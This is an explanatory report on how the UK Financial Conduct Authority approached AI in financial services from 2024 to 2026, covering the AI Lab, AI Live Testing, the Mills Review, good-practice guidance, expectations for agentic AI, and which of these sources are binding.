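 They are much weaker as reasons not to explain the existing rules, which is what firms had been asking for.

The law firm BCLP said that the Update failed to "materially advance our practical understanding" of the FCA's approach. Samantha Paul, a lawyer at the firm, gave it a C+ in Law360's *UK FCA's soft-touch AI oversight* (2024), calling it a solid start that did not explain how the government's principles translate into existing rules. That criticism is a little harsh, because the FCA did match each principle to rules. But it rarely said what a firm must do to comply. For example, it did not tell lenders which tests for bias would satisfy it.

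The approach also depends on firms being able to control what they buy. The FCA feared that Big Tech companies would offer AI on "take-it-or-leave-it" terms, and a bank offered such terms cannot easily insist on seeing how a model works. The FCA's answer was a planned regime for critical third parties, meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The regime could cover a provider of AI models only if the Treasury designated it.

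Firms had asked for guidance in 2019 and for worked examples of good practice in 2023. The FCA published examples in *AI in financial services* in October 2026.

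## Why did the FCA set up an AI Lab, and how did it move from testing to guidance?

The FCA opened an AI Lab on 17 October 2024, six months after the AI Update. Firms could use it to test AI systems and tell the FCA what was holding them back. The FCA published examples of good practice two years later.

The FCA set up the Lab partly to meet demand. It already ran the Digital Sandbox, where firms could test products on synthetic and other data instead of on real customers. One user, Finexos, built a tool there that uses people's bank data to estimate how much they can afford to borrow. In her anniversary speech, Rusu said the Digital Sandbox had received 53 applications involving AI in its 14 months as a permanent service. That was almost half of all applications, though only about four a month.

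Some firms also needed answers from more than one regulator. A company whose chatbot sells insurance, for instance, has to follow both the FCA's rules and data protection law. The FCA works with the regulators for data protection, competition and communications through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which had opened an AI and Digital Hub in April 2024 to guide innovators on such questions. Rusu said the FCA was also exploring closer work with the DRCF on the Lab.

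### The four original parts

| Part | What happened in it | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Spotlight | Firms showed how they were using AI | A showcase day planned for 28 January 2025 and an online collection of examples |
| AI Sprint | Firms, academics, regulators and consumer representatives discussed how finance could adopt AI safely | The idea for AI Live Testing |
| AI Input Zone | Anyone could comment online on uses of AI, obstacles and the existing rules | Views for the FCA's policy staff |
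| Supercharged Sandbox | Firms experimented with more computing power and better data | Tests from October 2025 |

Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* links the Sprint to AI Live Testing. The Input Zone was open from 4 November 2024 to 31 January 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services FCA developments and emerging enforcement risks* (2025), and the FCA was inviting comments through it again in June 2026. The FCA did not propose AI Live Testing until April 2025, although the Regulation Tomorrow article lists it among the Lab's first components.

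Three of the AI Lab's four parts collected information or opinions. The fourth, the Supercharged Sandbox, gave firms tools to build with, but it took a year to arrive. In June 2025 the FCA announced that it would run the service with NVIDIA, the American chip company, and testing began that October. The service adds computing power, data and AI software to the Digital Sandbox for firms that are still experimenting. No real customers take part, so a bad model can't hurt anyone, but firms also can't find out how a model performs with real customers.

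### Why prototypes stalled

AI Live Testing was meant to fill that gap. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses, only 15 of which came from firms the FCA regulates. The other 52 included consultancies, AI specialists and large technology companies, many of which had a commercial interest in faster adoption. Their enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that the scheme was needed. The obstacles they described are more informative because they are so specific.

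Many firms had built working prototypes but never launched them, partly because it was hard to decide when a model was ready. A firm might not know whether a model needed 90% accuracy or 95%, or whether it had to match a human employee or do much better. A model can also get worse after launch, as the firm's customers come to differ from those in the training data.

Senior managers also feared personal consequences if a model they had approved went wrong. A few respondents said it was unclear what counted as "reasonable steps" under the SM&CR when a firm used AI. Firms that bought models also faced suppliers who might be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases and margins of error.

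Some respondents argued that reliably good results under realistic conditions might be enough assurance, even when nobody could explain step by step how a system worked. This offered a way round the problem of explanation, which Woolard had left open in 2019. It fits the FCA's focus on outcomes well, but it would not help a customer who wants to know why the bank refused her.

### How AI Live Testing works

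The service is voluntary and firms compete for places, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025). To enter, a firm must be active in UK financial markets and have a mature prototype. It must also intend to launch the system soon, according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026).

FCA staff and Advai, a London company that specialises in AI testing, then help the firm decide how to evaluate the system, who should be responsible for it, and how to monitor it once it is live. In return, the FCA sees up close how firms use AI, which it says will inform its future approach.

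The first group, which started in October 2025, was NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows, Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl. Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* lists debt resolution, financial advice and customer engagement among the uses they explored.

The second group, which began testing in April 2026, consisted of Barclays, Experian, UBS, GoCardless, Aereve, Coadjute, Palindrome and Scottish Widows. Their projects included payments made by AI agents, detecting money laundering, and support for people choosing investments. The FCA (2026) described all eight as "new firms" when it announced the group, but Scottish Widows had also been in the first group, so the two groups contain 14 different firms.

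The FCA had promised an evaluation at the end of a process lasting about 12 months. According to its *FS25/5*, it will publish the evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the tests made any system safer. Even then, the evaluation will cover only volunteers that the FCA selected, and these firms are probably more careful than most. Respondents had asked the FCA to keep the tests separate from supervision, presumably because a firm will be less open about a model's faults if its supervisor can learn of them.

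Some evidence suggests that the schemes encouraged firms to experiment. In December 2025, The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* reported that British banks were ahead of banks elsewhere in Europe in testing AI agents that deal with customers, partly because of the FCA's approach. But the first live tests had begun only two months earlier. The article also mentions uncertainty about how the European Union's AI Act will treat such agents, which may explain much of the difference.

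### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the regulators of waiting to see what harm AI would do. It recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, as the law firm Latham & Watkins reported in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The MPs wanted the guidance to explain how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and what the FCA expects of senior managers when AI causes harm.

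The FCA agreed to publish further guidance but still says it does not plan extra regulations for AI. In June 2026 it promised examples covering governance, model testing, fairness to customers and explainability, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement* (2026).

The committee was right about guidance, which firms had been asking the FCA to make clearer since 2019. It was a little unfair if it meant that the FCA had done nothing. The FCA had surveyed firms three times and opened two testing services, though the services were only three months old.

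### The Mills Review

Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) noted that the FCA's own study of AI in retail finance followed the MPs' criticism. Work on the study had begun in late 2025, before the committee reported. According to the FCA's *Purpose of the review*, the regulator's board had asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could transform retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. He invited views until 24 February 2026, as the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* records, and received 140 written submissions.

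The report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), appeared on 6 July. It described five ways of using AI, ordered from the most human involvement to the least. In the first, a person uses AI as a tool, and in the second, the person and the AI plan together. In the third, the AI recommends and the person decides. In the fourth, the AI prepares a transaction and the person approves it. In the fifth, the AI acts continuously within limits the person has set, and the person only checks the results. Mills expected few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous.

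He predicted that by 2030 firms would build AI into almost every function and consumers would delegate financial tasks to AI agents. Whoever controlled those agents could gain market power, because an agent decides which products a customer sees. He also predicted that criminals would use AI to make fraud and cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more convincing.

Mills thought delegation could do people a lot of good. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, and £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. In a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, one in five adults was open to letting AI make decisions for them. Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework* puts the figure at 28% among people who already used AI, and reports that 67% worried about a lack of protection for products bought this way. Few people have used such an agent, so these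 answers are only a rough guide to what they will do. A more immediate concern is that about 26% already trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realised that formal routes to redress would not cover it.

Mills made seven priority recommendations to the FCA:

- secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that do not
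- strengthen coordination and oversight across the whole financial system
- monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt regulatory frameworks
- expand the AI Lab
- lay the foundations for agentic finance
- use AI agents in the FCA's own supervision, which became the "agentic regulator" plan
- develop a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money

The review decided against new rules for firms that the FCA already regulates, though newspapers reported it both as a decision against new rules and as a call for tougher ones. Mills concluded that the overall framework "remains sound" and warned against a rush to write rules. The law firm Freshfields (2026) also noted that he recommended neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform.

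Mills's recommendations on the perimeter and on autonomous models give some support to the second reading. A general-purpose chatbot can influence what people do with their money while its maker stays outside the FCA's supervision, and a change to the perimeter could bring the maker under supervision. But Mills drafted no new rules and left the decisions to the FCA's board and executives.

Mills's support for the framework carries somewhat less weight because he was partly assessing his own work. He called himself an "almost former regulator" and said he was proud to have helped build the Consumer Duty. But no firm that responded wanted to change how the SM&CR assigns responsibility. Respondents wanted clarity about how to apply the existing regime.

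Mills's most serious doubt concerned the system as a whole. He raised the theoretical possibility that, if enough people told AI agents to find them the best deal, money could move continuously between providers and change how firms price savings or insurance. Many firms might also rely on the same model and make the same mistake at once. The market could go wrong even if every firm satisfied the Consumer Duty, because the duty applies to firms individually. He proposed that the FCA monitor the models and suppliers that firms share, in addition to supervising the firms themselves.

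### Examples of good and poor practice

The FCA published its examples on 19 October 2026, within the committee's deadline. It took them from its supervision, discussions with industry, and the Lab, including both testing services. Firms outside the Lab could therefore learn something from the tests, although the evaluation of AI Live Testing was still months away.

According to Latham & Watkins, the paper focuses on three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers; governance and accountability; and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services running). The first two cover what the MPs had asked about. Explainability, which the FCA had promised to address, is not among the three.

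The FCA also warned firms about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). Respondents had raised a related problem a year earlier, when they asked what a firm should do if its supplier would not explain a model.

Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported some lawyers' warning that the FCA could take enforcement action over failings it had detected at more than 200 firms.

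A month later, on 19 November, the FCA (2026) launched an online platform of real examples of AI in financial services and called it a world first. It is meant to help firms spot trends and opportunities, much like the AI Spotlight's collection of examples.

### Expectations for AI agents

On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as to regulated firms. In a March paper, the DRCF had already examined how a single agent can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at once, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*.

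For technology companies, the main question is whether they need authorisation. An app that only displays fund prices may not need it. If the app also recommends a particular fund to a particular user, that may be regulated advice, and if it can pay for the fund, it may be providing a payment service. *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) noted that companies may have to repeat the assessment as they extend a product. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reported that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it, and that the FCA will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary.

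A regulated firm remains responsible for its AI agents whether it builds or buys them. It must understand how much autonomy they have and be able to control them in real time, including under stress. It should also prepare for customers who use their own agents. When an agent requests a payment, the bank needs to know that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do. The FCA asked firms to consider whether they should accept such payments and who would be liable if one went wrong.

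Banks will find this hard to do. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard pointed out in its account of the Mills Review that the UK has no definition of an agent's identity. Mills wanted agents to have an identity that firms could verify, and authority that customers could limit and withdraw. Companies have begun to write their own standards, which may not be compatible. The FCA has so far told firms what to establish but has not given them a common way to do it.

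The FCA tells consumers that they can approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits set in advance, and that they should find out beforehand what protection they would have. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported on 30 November that the FCA had also outlined good and poor practice for firms and said that agents need clear limits. The AI Lab is due to offer more help and, according to Charltons Quantum, has a new Agentic Academy. The FCA also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms and technology providers.

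### What is binding

| Source | Legal status |
|---|---|
| The requirement for authorisation | Binding law, with a boundary set by Parliament |
| The Consumer Duty and the SM&CR | Binding on the firms they cover |
| The AI Update of April 2024 | An explanation of existing rules |
| The Mills Review | Recommendations to the FCA |
| The good-practice paper of October 2026 | Guidance, with examples |
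| The expectations for agentic AI of November 2026 | Guidance on existing law, which is itself binding |
| The platform of AI use cases | Information only |

According to Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA's earlier publications on AI created no new AI rules, but existing rules apply. The FCA takes the same line on good-practice papers in general. When it published one on the Consumer Duty in July 2026, it said the examples were not intended to introduce new requirements, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas of improvement* (2026).

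A firm therefore does not break the law merely by departing from an example. But if its AI harms customers, the FCA can ask whether the senior manager responsible took reasonable steps, and a manager who ignored a published example of poor practice will find it much harder to show that they did.
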